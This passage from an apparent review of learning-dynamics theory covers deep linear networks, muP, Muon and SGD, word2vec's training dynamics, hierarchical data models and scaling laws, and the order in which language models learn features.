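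Rawal and DeWeese also find that the student learns several features of the target together as it escapes the first saddle. If the teacher combines two independent features with strengths 3 and 1, and the inputs are whitened, the student's overlaps with them grow in a 3:1 ratio throughout the escape. This is consistent with the strong-first order of deep linear networks, because a linear network with one output has only one mode and so has no sequence either. A language model has an output for every token in its vocabulary, and the theory has not yet been extended to that case.

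Skip connections, which let a signal bypass a layer, probably reduce the effect of depth on the first plateau. Zhang and colleagues compared four-layer networks with and without them. A network with a connection around one layer learned much like a three-layer network, and one with a connection around two layers learned like a two-layer network, because the bypassed layers could stay near zero while the others learned. A transformer's residual stream lets the signal bypass every attention and feed-forward layer. Together with Rawal and DeWeese's result, this suggests that a transformer with dozens of layers need not have the very long plateaus that a network of the same depth without skip connections would have if every layer started with small weights.

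### How activity flows through the layers

Other work on depth takes the weights as given and tracks how the tokens change from layer to layer, so "time" in its equations means depth, not training time.

*On the Diverse Dynamical Behaviors Arising in Deep Linear Transformers* (Li, Maranzatto and colleagues, 2026) treats tokens as points on a sphere that move as they pass through a stack of linear attention layers with identical weights and no feed-forward layers. In two dimensions each token is an angle, and the other tokens affect it only through one complex number, which measures how tightly they all gather around two opposite points.

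Li and colleagues prove that, depending on the weights, the tokens all gather at two opposite points and stop, form two clusters that keep rotating, or oscillate forever without clustering. The proofs cover starting positions of a special form and, in two of the four cases studied, positions close to it.

In simulations with 200 tokens in 100 dimensions, linear attention behaved as the two-dimensional theory predicts. With exponential scores, as in softmax but without the normalisation, the tokens usually gathered at one point instead of two, and they clustered in one setting where tokens under linear attention did not. Removing the exponential can therefore change the qualitative behaviour of a deep stack, although it may make little difference in a single layer with a long prompt.

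These results describe what a stack of attention layers can do with given weights. They don't predict which weights training would find.

### Why near-linear behaviour is weak evidence about training

Trained language models can be surprisingly close to linear in one respect. In *As Language Models Scale, Low-order Linear Depth Dynamics Emerge*, Nettasinghe and Joseph (2026) studied three sizes of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. At each layer in turn, they nudged the last token's internal vector along a direction associated with a concept such as toxicity, and measured how far the final output shifted along the concept's direction. This gave a layer-by-layer profile of the model's sensitivity.

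They then tried to predict the profile with a linear model of only 32 dimensions. To build it, they held the other tokens' vectors fixed and measured how each layer transforms small changes in the last token's vector. They compared the linear model's predictions with measurements on separate prompts from ten tasks. The average rank correlation, which is 1 when two profiles order the layers identically, was about 0.77 for the smallest model, 0.81 for the medium one and 0.995 for the largest.

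Nettasinghe and Joseph also used the linear model to choose how to spread a nudge across the layers of the largest model. Spreading the nudge evenly often took two to five times as much energy (the sum of the squared nudges) to produce the same effect.

The trend with size comes from three models in one family, and it didn't hold for every task individually. The largest of the three is thousands of times smaller than Kimi K3. A correlation also doesn't measure errors in overall scale. Nettasinghe and Joseph describe the linear model as a local approximation, not a general law of how transformers compute.

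The GPT-2 result describes how outputs respond to small changes in activity when the weights are fixed, so it doesn't show that larger transformers also train like deep linear networks. The training equations of deep linear networks describe how the weights change, and they are nonlinear in the weights even though the network's output is linear in its input.

Two networks can also learn exactly the same linear function in different ways. In the earlier worked example, a single weight matrix learned all three modes together, while two matrices learned them one after another. Both ended with the same function, so examining that function could not reveal whether the modes had been learned together or in sequence.

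Almost any smooth function looks linear if the changes are small enough, so the interesting part of the GPT-2 result is that 32 dimensions are enough, which is a property of the trained model's structure. But the linear model is different for each prompt, and holding the other tokens fixed leaves out much of the context-dependent computation that distinguishes a transformer from a linear network. Researchers would need checkpoints from during training to test whether the singular values of the weights grew in the order and at the times that the training equations predict.

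### Composition across attention layers

No one has yet solved a model of training in which several attention layers learn to work together. Induction heads are the standard small example, because each relies on information that a head in an earlier layer has copied. The induction head has little information to use until the earlier head copies reliably, and the copying does little to lower the loss until the induction head uses the result. The learning signal for each head therefore depends on the other head, much as the signal for each matrix in a deep linear network depends on the neighbouring matrices.

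Theorists can separate this dependence into independent modes in a deep linear network, but nobody knows how to do that for attention. Even without the softmax, the output of a linear attention layer is a cubic function of the tokens, because they enter through the keys, queries and values. Stacking two such layers gives a function of degree nine. Softmax and feed-forward layers complicate the function further, and any head in the first layer might combine with any head in the second.

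The general theorems of Zhang and colleagues apply to such a stack, so its smaller versions are fixed points of the full network. But the theorems don't establish whether training visits those points, in what order or for how long. Zhang and colleagues also leave open which layers of a transformer gain effective units when its solution becomes more complex. No solved model yet combines deep nonlinear training with composition across attention layers, so researchers can't yet calculate the order in which such circuits form in a full transformer and have to measure it.

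## Initialisation and optimisers in real training runs

The tendency to learn stronger patterns first depends on small starting weights and gradient flow. Developers of large models usually choose starting weights that keep training stable, and they train with Adam or Muon. Changing either the starting weights or the optimiser in this way can remove the tendency, even in a deep linear network.

### Lazy and rich training

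Large, unequal starting weights make a deep linear network lazy. Multiplying the output by a large fixed number α has a similar effect in almost any network. For example, a network with a single weight w and output α(w² − 1) might start at w = 1 and be trained to output 2. With α = 100, w only has to move to 1.01. The output's sensitivity to w, 2αw, rises by 1 per cent, so the network behaves almost as if it were linear in its weight. With α = 0.1, w has to reach 4.58, so the sensitivity more than quadruples.

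In a larger network, the sensitivities to all the weights combine into the neural tangent kernel, which measures how a training step on one input changes the output on another. In the lazy regime, the kernel stays nearly fixed, so theorists can often calculate the result of training, but the hidden features hardly change. In the rich regime, both the features and the kernel change.

Simon and colleagues reproduce an experiment by Chizat and others in which a student with 200 ReLU units learns from a teacher with three. With α = 0.1, the student's weight vectors grew and clustered around the teacher's three directions. With α = 30, they barely moved, although the loss still fell.

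How the output is scaled with width also affects whether training is lazy or rich. If the output is a sum over n hidden units, dividing the sum by √n makes training lazy as n grows, while dividing it by n keeps training rich because the weights have to move further to produce the same output. But Simon and colleagues note that networks in rich training often learn features one at a time only when the starting weights are even smaller, so a large model can learn features without passing through long plateaus.

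### Learning rates that transfer across widths

Yang and Hu turned this analysis of width into rules called maximal update parameterisation, or muP. The rules set the size of the starting weights and the learning rate in each layer so that features change at the same pace at any network width.

Under Adam, a hidden layer's learning rate η has to shrink as 1/n, where n is the number of inputs to each unit, to keep the change in activations per update constant as the network widens. The contributions of a unit's random starting weights partly cancel, so their sum grows as √n, and starting weights of size 1/√n keep it steady. Adam divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of its typical size, so every weight moves by roughly η at each step. The contributions of these changes tend to add up, because the update was computed from similar inputs, and the unit's activation changes by about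 nη. Widening a network from 256 to 8,192 units, for example, reduces a learning rate of 0.0064 to 0.0002. The embedding layer needs no such reduction, because each token selects only one weight per unit.

With these factors in place, the best base learning rate should be the same at every sufficiently large width. Developers can then find it on a small model and reuse it on a large one. Simon and colleagues show an experiment in which the best learning rate for transformers trained on Wikipedia text fell with width under the standard rules but stayed nearly constant under muP. *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026) reports that researchers have validated the method on transformers of up to 6.7 billion parameters and studied it up to 10 billion. A 10-billion-parameter model has more than 50,000 times as many parameters as the networks used to test the teacher-student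 theories.

This success is narrow. The argument tracks only the typical sizes of activations and updates, which is probably why it requires so few assumptions about the data. It gives the factor by which to change the learning rate, but developers still have to search for the base value. It doesn't predict the final loss, or which features the network learns and in what order. Changing depth requires separate rules, and Simon and colleagues describe two candidate scalings that lead transformers to qualitatively different solutions.

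The reason muP works is also in doubt. The only formal proof of transfer across widths covers linear networks. *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (2026) finds that learning rates transfer well even where the theory's assumptions fail, and that training becomes unstable if the embedding layer's learning rate is too small. *μ-Parametrization for Mixture of Experts* (2025) tested muP and a simplified version, which has no theoretical guarantee of feature learning, on models that send each token to a few of many feed-forward networks, or "experts". Learning rates transferred under both, though the best value rose slightly with width. Successful transfer is therefore weak evidence for muP's full derivation.

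The rules also have practical limits. Research cited in *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) suggests that muP helps mainly early in training unless developers also adjust weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at each step. New architectures can also require new derivations. *GQA-μP* (Chickering, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows this for a common form of attention in which several query heads share keys and values.

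### How quickly training erases the starting weights

If initialisation decides whether training is lazy or rich, its effects might persist in the finished network. Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* They multiplied the random starting weights of image classifiers by factors from 0.1 to 2.5, trained the networks on CIFAR-10, and measured how much test accuracy varied with the starting scale.

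Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the gradient from a small batch of examples. With SGD and a low learning rate, test accuracy fell from 85.0 per cent at the smallest scale to 58.6 per cent at the largest, although all these networks fitted more than 99.5 per cent of the training examples. Training for 5,000 epochs (passes through the data) instead of 300 barely changed the gap. With Adam, AdamW or Muon, accuracy varied by only 4 to 5 percentage points.

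But the optimiser was only part of the cause. A well-tuned SGD recipe, with a higher learning rate, momentum, weight decay and altered copies of the images, removed the variation completely and reached 94.2 per cent accuracy. Das and colleagues conclude that training erases the starting scale, and that the whole recipe determines how fast. For weight decay, the amount of erasure depends on its strength multiplied by the sum of the learning rates so far, which is why extra epochs at a low learning rate achieve so little.

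The two-layer linear network shows how weight decay does this. Gradient flow preserves the imbalance between the layers, p² − q², forever. Weight decay of strength γ makes it shrink:

τ d(p² − q²)/dt = −2γ(p² − q²)

With τ = 1 and γ = 0.01, an imbalance of 10 takes 115 units of time to fall to 1. In the earlier example with this imbalance, the network had half-learned all three modes by t = 0.07. Weight decay would eventually remove the imbalance, but far too late to restore the strong-first order. A finished network can therefore contain no evidence of its starting scale, even though that scale determined the order in which it learned.

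### Muon and the order of learning

Most leading open mixture-of-experts models now use Muon for their weight matrices, according to *Muon Makes the First Mixture-of-Experts Layer Harder to Balance* (Hernanz, 2026). They include DeepSeek-V4, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. Arcee also used Muon to train Trinity Large, a 400-billion-parameter model, on 17 trillion tokens (*Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report*, Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026). Nemotron 3 Ultra used AdamW instead. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives faster convergence and better stability as the reasons for choosing Muon, though both DeepSeek-V4 and Motif 3 keep AdamW for some parameters.

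Muon orthogonalises each update, setting all its singular values close to 1. Dragutinović and colleagues analyse an idealised version, spectral gradient flow, which sets the values to exactly 1 and omits momentum. For deep linear networks, they build on earlier work by Vasudeva and others.

In ordinary gradient flow, the strength of a mode's path through the first layer grows at the rate q(s − pq). The factor q causes the plateau and the factor s − pq favours strong modes. Orthogonalising removes both, so for each unfinished mode, with τ = 1,

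dp/dt = dq/dt = 1

From a start near zero, p and q both equal t, and the mode's strength is a(t) = min(t², s). It is complete at time √s. The modes of strength 4, 1 and 0.25 then develop as follows:

| Time | Mode with s = 4 | Mode with s = 1 | Mode with s = 0.25 | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 17.06 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 14.63 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 9.00 |
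| 1.5 | 2.25 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 3.06 |
| 2 | 4.00 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0 |

The completion times are in the ratio 2 : 1 : 0.5, so the weakest mode finishes first, the reverse of gradient flow. The error falls without plateaus because the weights never pass near a saddle. (The times themselves aren't comparable with those for gradient flow, because each method has its own learning rate.)

Spectral flow also changes the mistakes a half-trained network makes. In the earlier example with four living things, gradient flow temporarily raised the prediction that a salmon can fly to 0.38. Under spectral flow, the network finishes learning the canary–salmon distinction at t = 1, before the broader modes, and the prediction is then −0.26. The network now overstates the difference between the two animals, whereas under gradient flow it overgeneralised from one to the other.

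Early stopping also no longer filters out noise under spectral flow. In the noisy-teacher example, the signal had strength 3.25 in the training data and the strongest noise mode had strength 1.71. Spectral flow finishes fitting the strongest noise mode, and therefore all the noise, at t = 1.31, before it finishes learning the signal at t = 1.80.

Dragutinović and colleagues derive a similar result for linear attention trained on in-context regression. Spectral flow trains all the heads together instead of one at a time. For long prompts, each head's training time is proportional to c^(−1/3), where c is the variance of the head's input direction. If the variances are 0.4 and 0.1, the weaker direction takes 1.6 times as long as the stronger one, compared with 16 times under gradient flow. The proof assumes that each head starts out aligned with one direction, which happens by itself under gradient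 flow but not under spectral flow. In simulations without this assumption, the heads still learned together.

Adam is harder to analyse because it rescales each weight separately, which mixes the modes. In the special case of a diagonal linear network, a common simplification of Adam that uses only the sign of each gradient follows the same equations as spectral flow.

### What networks lose without the order

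Losing the strong-first order can help or harm when the training data contain a spurious feature, one that predicts the answer in training but not elsewhere. In the earlier experiment with MNIST digits and an added pixel, gradient descent did better than Muon when the pixel was faint and worse when it was bright.

With the faint pixel, the two optimisers also produced different final networks. When the digit and the pixel indicated different labels, the network trained with SGD followed the digit more often, even after 100 epochs, while the network trained with Muon followed the pixel more often. Dragutinović and colleagues could read both features from the last hidden layer of either network, so the optimiser had changed how much each feature affected the network's predictions, not which features the network contained.

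A second experiment tested whether networks find structure shared by several domains. Seven input domains each represented the numbers 1 to 4 with their own vectors, seven output domains each had their own decoder, and all of them shared one hidden layer. Training covered only 14 of the 49 pairs of input and output domains. SGD learned a rank-4 solution that worked for all 49 pairs. Spectral gradient descent fitted the 14 training pairs equally well but failed on most of the others. A shared solution receives gradients from many pairs at once, so it grows fastest under gradient descent. Spectral gradient descent removes this advantage because it orthogonalises the gradient, which discards its size.

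In the third experiment, Dragutinović and colleagues trained a two-layer softmax transformer with two heads per layer to continue sequences that move around a circle of eight numbers in steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 or −3. They then tested it on steps of −2. Trained with SGD, the transformer predicted these nearly as well as steps of 2, but trained with Muon, it did badly. Adam and AdamW also failed to generalise. When the researchers made AdamW activate the weights gradually, head by head, the transformer did better on the unseen step. This supports their explanation, although the result depended heavily on the learning rate.

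This is weak evidence about large transformers. SGD's advantage disappeared when Dragutinović and colleagues added layer normalisation or feed-forward layers, switched to cross-entropy loss, or reduced the rank of the heads. Language models normally use the first three.

### Optimisers in language models

SGD trains GPT-style models poorly, so the practical comparison is between Adam and Muon, neither of which follows gradient flow. *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* (Ruan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared them on GPT-2 models with 124 million and 354 million parameters. The Muon-trained models handled corrupted text better and performed better after fine-tuning on new tasks. Their activations were also spread more evenly over many directions. Dragutinović and colleagues interpreted a similar spread in the weights of their seven-domain network as a sign of memorisation.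 This kind of spread, or high rank, is harmful when the task has a low-rank solution that the network misses, but it may be useful when the data contain many weak patterns worth learning.

In *Relative Generalization Invariance of LLM Pretraining*, an overlapping group (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained GPT models of 124 million to 4.5 billion parameters with six optimisers, including Adam and Muon. On the smallest model, switching optimiser raised or lowered the loss by almost the same amount on every batch of validation text, but changing the source of the training data could change which text the model predicted relatively well. This suggests that data matter more than the optimiser for what a language model learns, though the six optimisers didn't include SGD. Similar losses on ordinary text also don't show that two models would behave alike on unfamiliar tasks such as the unseen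 step of −2.

Predictions based on Muon's equal-sized updates can also be wrong in a more realistic network. In a mixture-of-experts model, a router chooses the experts for each token, and busy experts tend to become busier because they receive more training. Muon's updates are the same size however many tokens an expert receives, so Hernanz expected it to weaken this feedback. But in models with 55 million active parameters, Muon made the first mixture-of-experts layer harder to balance. The corrections needed to keep that layer's experts equally busy covered a range of 0.194, compared with 0.084 under AdamW. The change came mainly from using Muon on the rest of the network, not on the router.

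### Changing the data instead of the optimiser

The attention theory also led to an intervention that researchers tried on language models. *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (Gangavarapu, Li and colleagues, 2026) starts from sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), a compute-intensive method that often generalises well. At each step, SAM moves the weights a small distance ρ in the direction that raises the loss fastest, computes the gradient there, and uses it to update the original weights.

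In linear attention trained by gradient descent, a head's value weight u starts to grow at the rate c²u² on a direction of variance c. For SAM, Gangavarapu and colleagues derived

τ du/dt = c²u² − (2ρ/√3)c²u

SAM slows every direction, and Gangavarapu and colleagues prove that it makes the learning times more even in relative terms, but the guaranteed effect can be tiny. For example, with variances of 0.4 and 0.1 and starting weights of 0.01, the weaker direction takes 16.09 times as long as the stronger one to reach half its final weight under gradient descent, and 16.03 times as long under SAM. This is with 2ρ/√3 set to 0.009, close to the largest value the theorem allows. In simulations of whole training runs, the drops in the loss were visibly more even under SAM.

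Gangavarapu and colleagues then tried to get the same benefit with less compute by repeating training examples that contain only hard features. The toy model makes this plausible, since doubling a direction's variance cuts its waiting time to a quarter.

To find the hard examples, the researchers trained a small language model, Pythia-70M, for a third of an epoch on MathInstruct, a set of 262,000 mathematics problems with answers. They recorded the model's loss on every example at five checkpoints and used these losses to divide the examples into two clusters. About 38 per cent fell into the cluster with the higher loss. The researchers repeated these examples when fine-tuning four larger models with 0.6 to 2.7 billion parameters, training only small matrices added to each model.

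The method improved accuracy on mathematics tests for all four models, by up to 18 per cent in relative terms, and it helped with both AdamW and Muon. In a control experiment, repeating the same number of random examples had almost no effect and repeating easy ones lowered accuracy, so the gain came from the choice of examples rather than from longer training.

A change to the data based on a toy model helped in real language models. But the theory predicted only the direction of the effect, and repeating hard examples could help for other reasons. The toy model also starts from nearly zero weights, whereas fine-tuning starts from a pretrained model, whose output may be nearly linear in the weights during fine-tuning. A test of the mechanism would track when the model learns particular easy and hard skills, and check whether repeating the hard examples brings those times closer together.

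## Language data in place of Gaussian data

The solvable models described so far mostly learn from artificial data, usually random numbers with simple correlations. Text, by contrast, consists of discrete tokens. Word frequencies roughly follow a power law, in which the thousandth most common word appears about a thousandth as often as the most common one. A word can depend on another word many sentences earlier, and words are grouped hierarchically into phrases and sentences. A single corpus also mixes many tasks, such as recalling facts, translating and continuing computer code.

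The power law alone would spread learning over a huge range of times. If a two-layer linear network has to map each word to its own usual successor, each word is a separate mode whose strength is the word's frequency, so a word a thousand times rarer takes about a thousand times as long to learn. The distribution also affects which abilities form. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, cites experiments by Chan and others in which transformers developed in-context learning only if the training data had both bursts of repeated items and a long tail of rare classes.

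A Gaussian distribution fitted to text would discard much of what a language model has to learn, and Simon and colleagues concede that data distributions have "defied simple characterization". Theorists have instead added one or two properties of text at a time to their models of the data.

### Word embeddings learn topics one at a time

Word2vec, an algorithm from 2013, gives each word a vector called an embedding. Training raises the inner product of two embeddings if the words often appear near each other and lowers it for words paired at random. Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, solved a close approximation. They replaced the loss with a simpler function that is accurate for small weights, and they weighted the word pairs so that common ones didn't dominate. Apart from a constant,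 the loss becomes

L = (g/4)·‖WWᵀ − M‖²

Here W has one row per word, g is a constant, and ‖ ‖² adds up the squares of all the entries. The target M comes from counting words:

Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)

Pᵢⱼ is how often words i and j appear near each other, and PᵢPⱼ is how often they would do so by chance. The entry is 0 for a pair that co-occurs at the chance rate, 1 for a pair that co-occurs three times as often, and −2 for a pair that never co-occurs.

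From small random weights, the embeddings learn the eigenvectors of M one after another, starting with the largest eigenvalue. Each mode grows along the same kind of sigmoid as in a deep linear network. If its strength starts at s₀² and its eigenvalue is λ, it reaches half its final strength at about

t = (1/λ)·ln(λ/s₀²)

This solution doesn't require whitened inputs or any other assumption about the data.

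A tiny language might have four equally common words, "senate" and "minister" about government and "river" and "bay" about geography. Compared with chance, each word appears twice as often near another copy of itself, 1.2 times as often near the other word on its topic, and 0.4 times as often near each word on the other topic. The corresponding entries of M are 0.67, 0.18 and −0.86. The mode that separates the topics has eigenvalue 2.56, and the modes that separate the two words within each topic have eigenvalue 0.48. Starting from 0.001, the embeddings half-learn the topics at t = 3.1 and the distinctions within them at t = 12.8.

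Karkada and colleagues tested the theory on 2 billion tokens of Wikipedia with a vocabulary of 10,000 words. The first three components of the embeddings corresponded to biography, government and geography. A military component came about tenth, and by the hundredth the components had no clear meaning. The modes' strengths followed the predicted curves closely, even with noisy gradients and ordinary starting weights. In word2vec itself, the components mixed slightly during training, but training followed a similar course overall.

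The final embeddings were also similar. On a test of analogies such as "man is to woman as king is to what?", word2vec scored 68.0 per cent and the approximation 65.1 per cent. Computing the top eigenvectors of M directly, without training, gave 66.3 per cent.

This is the best example so far of a solvable model whose quantitative predictions hold on real text. However, the weighting of word pairs removes much of the power law's effect. Word2vec does something similar by discarding many occurrences of common words, but language models normally train on every token. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) shows that, in a simplified next-token model, reweighting the squared loss makes all the modes develop at once instead of one after another.

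The order of learning also depends on the task. Saphra and Lopez (2018), in *Understanding Learning Dynamics Of Language Models with SVCCA*, found that a recurrent language model learned parts of speech before topics. A prediction based on word2vec's matrix would have been wrong about what this model learned first. One likely reason is that word2vec ignores word order within its window, whereas grammar strongly constrains the next word, which a language model is trained to predict.

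### Circles and maps from word statistics

Large language models represent the months of the year as points around a circle and historical years as points along a curve. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski et al., 2026) derives these shapes from the matrix M.

How often two months appear together depends mainly on the interval between them. Shifting every month by one therefore leaves the months' part of M unchanged, a property called translation symmetry. The eigenvectors of a matrix with this symmetry are waves around the year. The strongest are a sine and a cosine that complete one cycle per year, and plotting one against the other gives a circle.

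If co-occurrence falls exponentially with the interval, the wave with n cycles per year has an amplitude proportional to

aₙ = √(2σ / (1 + σ²π²n²))

The only free constant, σ, is the interval over which co-occurrence decays, measured in half-years. With σ = 0.5 (three months), the once-a-year wave has about 3.1 times the variance of the twice-a-year wave. The faster waves add ripples to the circle.

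The predicted curves closely matched word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and the internal vectors of a large language model. A version for sequences with two ends matched the representations of historical years. Because the 48 contiguous US states are unevenly spaced, the researchers had to calculate the waves for them numerically, and the agreement was more qualitative.

They also deleted every co-occurrence between two months from the word statistics and computed new embeddings, and the months still formed a circle in the right order. Many other words are seasonal too, such as "ski", which appears near "December" more often than near "August". Deleting the month pairs changes only 144 entries of M, whereas the season affects the entries for all the seasonal words. Korchinski, Bahri and Karkada (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, similarly explain why an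 analogy can survive the removal of all the word pairs that express it.

This suggests that removing direct statements of a fact from training data may not keep a model from learning it if many other words carry the same information. Filtering can still work in some cases. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes an experiment in which O'Brien and others used filtering to remove proxy knowledge for biohazardous capabilities from 6.9-billion-parameter models.

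The theory gives each word one fixed vector, but a language model adjusts its vectors to the context. "May", for example, can be a month or a verb. When a prompt made the meaning clear, the months' representations became more circular from layer to layer, which the theory doesn't explain. The comparison with large models also covers only the final geometry, not the order in which it formed.

### Hierarchy and the reach of a training set

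Pairs of nearby words give little information about how phrases combine. *Towards a theory of how the structure of language is acquired* (Cagnetta and Wyart, 2024) studies this with the random hierarchy model, an artificial grammar. It starts with one hidden symbol and replaces it with a pair of symbols, using one of m rules chosen at random. It then replaces each of those symbols in the same way, and so on down to the visible tokens. Each level has its own set of v symbols.

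The task is to predict the last token of a sequence. Tokens that share a recent ancestor in the tree are strongly correlated, and those that share only a distant one are weakly correlated. A network can use a correlation only if it stands out from the sampling noise in the training set. For an ancestor ℓ levels up, this requires about

P = v·m^(2ℓ−1) / (1 − m/v)

training sequences. With v = 32 and m = 8, the requirements are:

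| Level of shared ancestor | Earlier tokens within reach | Training sequences needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 340 |
| 2 | 3 | 22,000 |
| 3 | 7 | 1.4 million |

Each further level takes m² = 64 times as much data. Cagnetta and Wyart trained transformers on such sequences, and the loss fell in steps at roughly the predicted amounts of data. Counting whole eight-token sequences would require seeing all 67 million of them. Deep networks need far fewer because they can learn which pairs stand for the same hidden symbol and then reuse that symbol at the next level. Shallow networks can't do this efficiently. For the classification version of the model, *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (2023) found that shallow networks suffer from the "curse of dimensionality", while the data deep networks need grows only polynomially with input size.

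Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, apply the same reasoning to real text without assuming a grammar. They use two properties of a corpus:

- The strongest correlation between tokens n positions apart falls as n^(−β).
- The uncertainty about the next token, given the previous n tokens, approaches its minimum as n^(−γ).

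Sampling noise in a corpus of P tokens is about 1/√P. Correlations therefore stand out up to a distance of about P^(1/2β), which limits how much context a model can learn to use. Substituting this distance into the second rule gives the part of the loss that more data can still remove:

L(P) − L(∞) ∝ P^(−γ/2β)

For TinyStories, a collection of short stories generated by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the measured values are γ = 0.325 and β = 0.88, which gives an exponent of 0.185. Ten times as much text should extend the usable context 3.7-fold and reduce the removable loss by about 35 per cent. For WikiText, a set of Wikipedia articles, the exponent is 0.141, so the same increase in text should reduce the removable loss by about 28 per cent.

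Cagnetta and colleagues trained GPT-2-style transformers from scratch on different amounts of text from both corpora, and LLaMA-style transformers on TinyStories. The measured slopes were consistent with the predictions, which used no constants fitted to those slopes. The theory also predicts how the loss curves for different context lengths line up after rescaling, and the measured curves approximately matched this prediction.

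One of the theory's two inputs, γ, still depends on trained networks. Contexts are too varied to count, so Cagnetta and colleagues estimated γ from the losses of language models. Several architectures gave consistent values, which suggests that γ is a property of the text. The usable context in the experiments was only a few tens of tokens, far below the 100,000 or more that current models accept. The theory also compares separate models trained on different amounts of text, so it doesn't directly give the order of learning within one training run.

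### Which token statistics transformers learn first

Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2024), in *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers*, studied the order in which a transformer learns patterns within a training run. They call a pattern simple if it involves few tokens at once. They generated "clones" of WikiText that kept only interactions among up to a fixed number of tokens, using networks whose attention weights don't depend on the input and whose activations are squared between layers. Networks of one, two and three layers capture interactions among up to two, three and five tokens, respectively.

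They then trained an ordinary four-block transformer on the real text and tested it on the clones. For about the first 20 passes through the data, its loss was similar on all the clones. After about 60 passes, it stopped improving on the clones with only low-order interactions but kept improving on those with higher-order ones. The transformer therefore learned the low-order interactions first.

Their simplified networks suggest a mechanism. On artificial data with four-token interactions, a three-layer network plateaued at the best two-token approximation, then at the best three-token one. Its layers changed in order from last to first. In the equations for two layers, the first layer hardly moves until the second has grown, for the same reason that deep linear networks have plateaus.

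Later work found a related order in much larger models. In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) analysed 1,418 snapshots of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. They compared each model's predictions with n-gram probabilities, which are based on counts of short word sequences. The predictions first resembled single-word frequencies, then two-word statistics, and so on up to five words. Transformers, state-space models and a modern recurrent network all followed this order. Word frequency, n-gram probability and similarity in meaning to the context together explained up to 98 per cent of the variation in the models' word probabilities.

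The order has more than one possible cause, however. *Position* (2026), which argues for studying training dynamics, suggests that networks may learn frequent patterns first, and that frequent patterns in natural data happen to be low-order. *In-Context Occam's Razor* (2025) trained transformers on a mix of sequences in which the next token depended on one previous token and sequences in which it depended on three. The transformers learned the one-token rule reliably even when its sequences were a small part of the mix. They took longer to learn the three-token rule as the mix became more unbalanced, and a very narrow network never learned it. Frequency therefore affects the timing but doesn't seem to explain the whole advantage of low-order patterns.

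### Semantic development in a small transformer

Saxe and colleagues derived their theory of semantic development for a linear network. In *Extending a Mathematical Theory of the Emergence of Knowledge from the Experience*, Jones and McClelland (2025) tested it in a transformer with one layer and one attention head. They trained the transformer with cross-entropy to predict the next word in 92 sentences such as "robin can fly", built from eight plants and animals, four relations and 36 possible endings.

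The network learned in two phases. It first used only the relation, so after "can" it predicted verbs in proportion to their overall frequency. It learned to use the item more slowly. Information about the relation passes through two weight matrices, while information about the item passes through attention and four matrices.

In the second phase, the transformer separated plants from animals, then trees from flowers, and finally the oak from the pine. Jones and McClelland computed the strength of each distinction from the sentences. Stronger distinctions appeared earlier and rose more steeply, as in the linear theory. As expected, the transformer also temporarily made a mistake in which it increasingly predicted that a pine has leaves, then corrected this as it learned to distinguish the two trees.

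The ordering persisted after the change to next-word prediction, cross-entropy and a transformer's layers, but this transformer used little of what makes transformers powerful. Its attention stayed almost evenly split between the two input words, so the query and key weights hardly changed, and the feed-forward network played no part. Jones and McClelland reproduced the learning curves with a much simpler model, in effect a chain of matrices with normalisation and a softmax at the output. With a sentence such as "The robin in the tree has wings", the network would also have to learn which noun to attend to.

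In *Developmental approach reveals the statistical learning of Neural Language Models* (2026), language models trained on an artificial language learned how broad word categories behave before they distinguished the subcategories. They did not build the broad categories by merging narrow ones.

### When a complex feature displaces a shortcut

Strength and frequency are not the only ways to predict which of two features a network will use. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, define a feature as simple if it takes few bits to describe. They treat learning as the compression of a dataset's labels. The learner first pays to describe its rule, then pays for every label that the rule predicts imperfectly. For N examples, the cost that depends on the choice of rule is

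cost = (bits to describe the rule) + N × (excess bits per example)

The excess is measured against the true probabilities. A complex rule becomes worthwhile once its better predictions have repaid its longer description.

Suppose a network has to tell water birds from land birds in photographs. It could use the background, the bird's body, or a combination of the body with subtle clues about where each photograph was taken. Let the rules take 200, 1,400 and 6,400 bits to describe, with excess costs of 0.30, 0.06 and 0.01 bits per photograph. The total costs in bits are:

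| Photographs | Background | Body | Body and location clues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 500 | 1,460 | 6,410 |
| 20,000 | 6,200 | 2,600 | 6,600 |
| 200,000 | 60,200 | 13,400 | 8,400 |

The learner switches from the background to the body at 1,200/0.24 = 5,000 photographs, and from the body to the combination at 5,000/0.05 = 100,000. Between those sizes, it relies on the body, which will still work in new places. More data first removes a shortcut, but can later make the learner depend on clues that fail elsewhere. If the background predicted the label better, so that the body's advantage was 0.12 bits instead of 0.24, the first switch would need 10,000 photographs.

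Marty and colleagues tested the theory on handwritten digits to which they had added a colour and a small watermark. The colour was a simple but unreliable clue to the label, while using the watermarks required memorising many patterns. As the training set grew, the networks changed the features they relied on in the same order as the ideal compressor.

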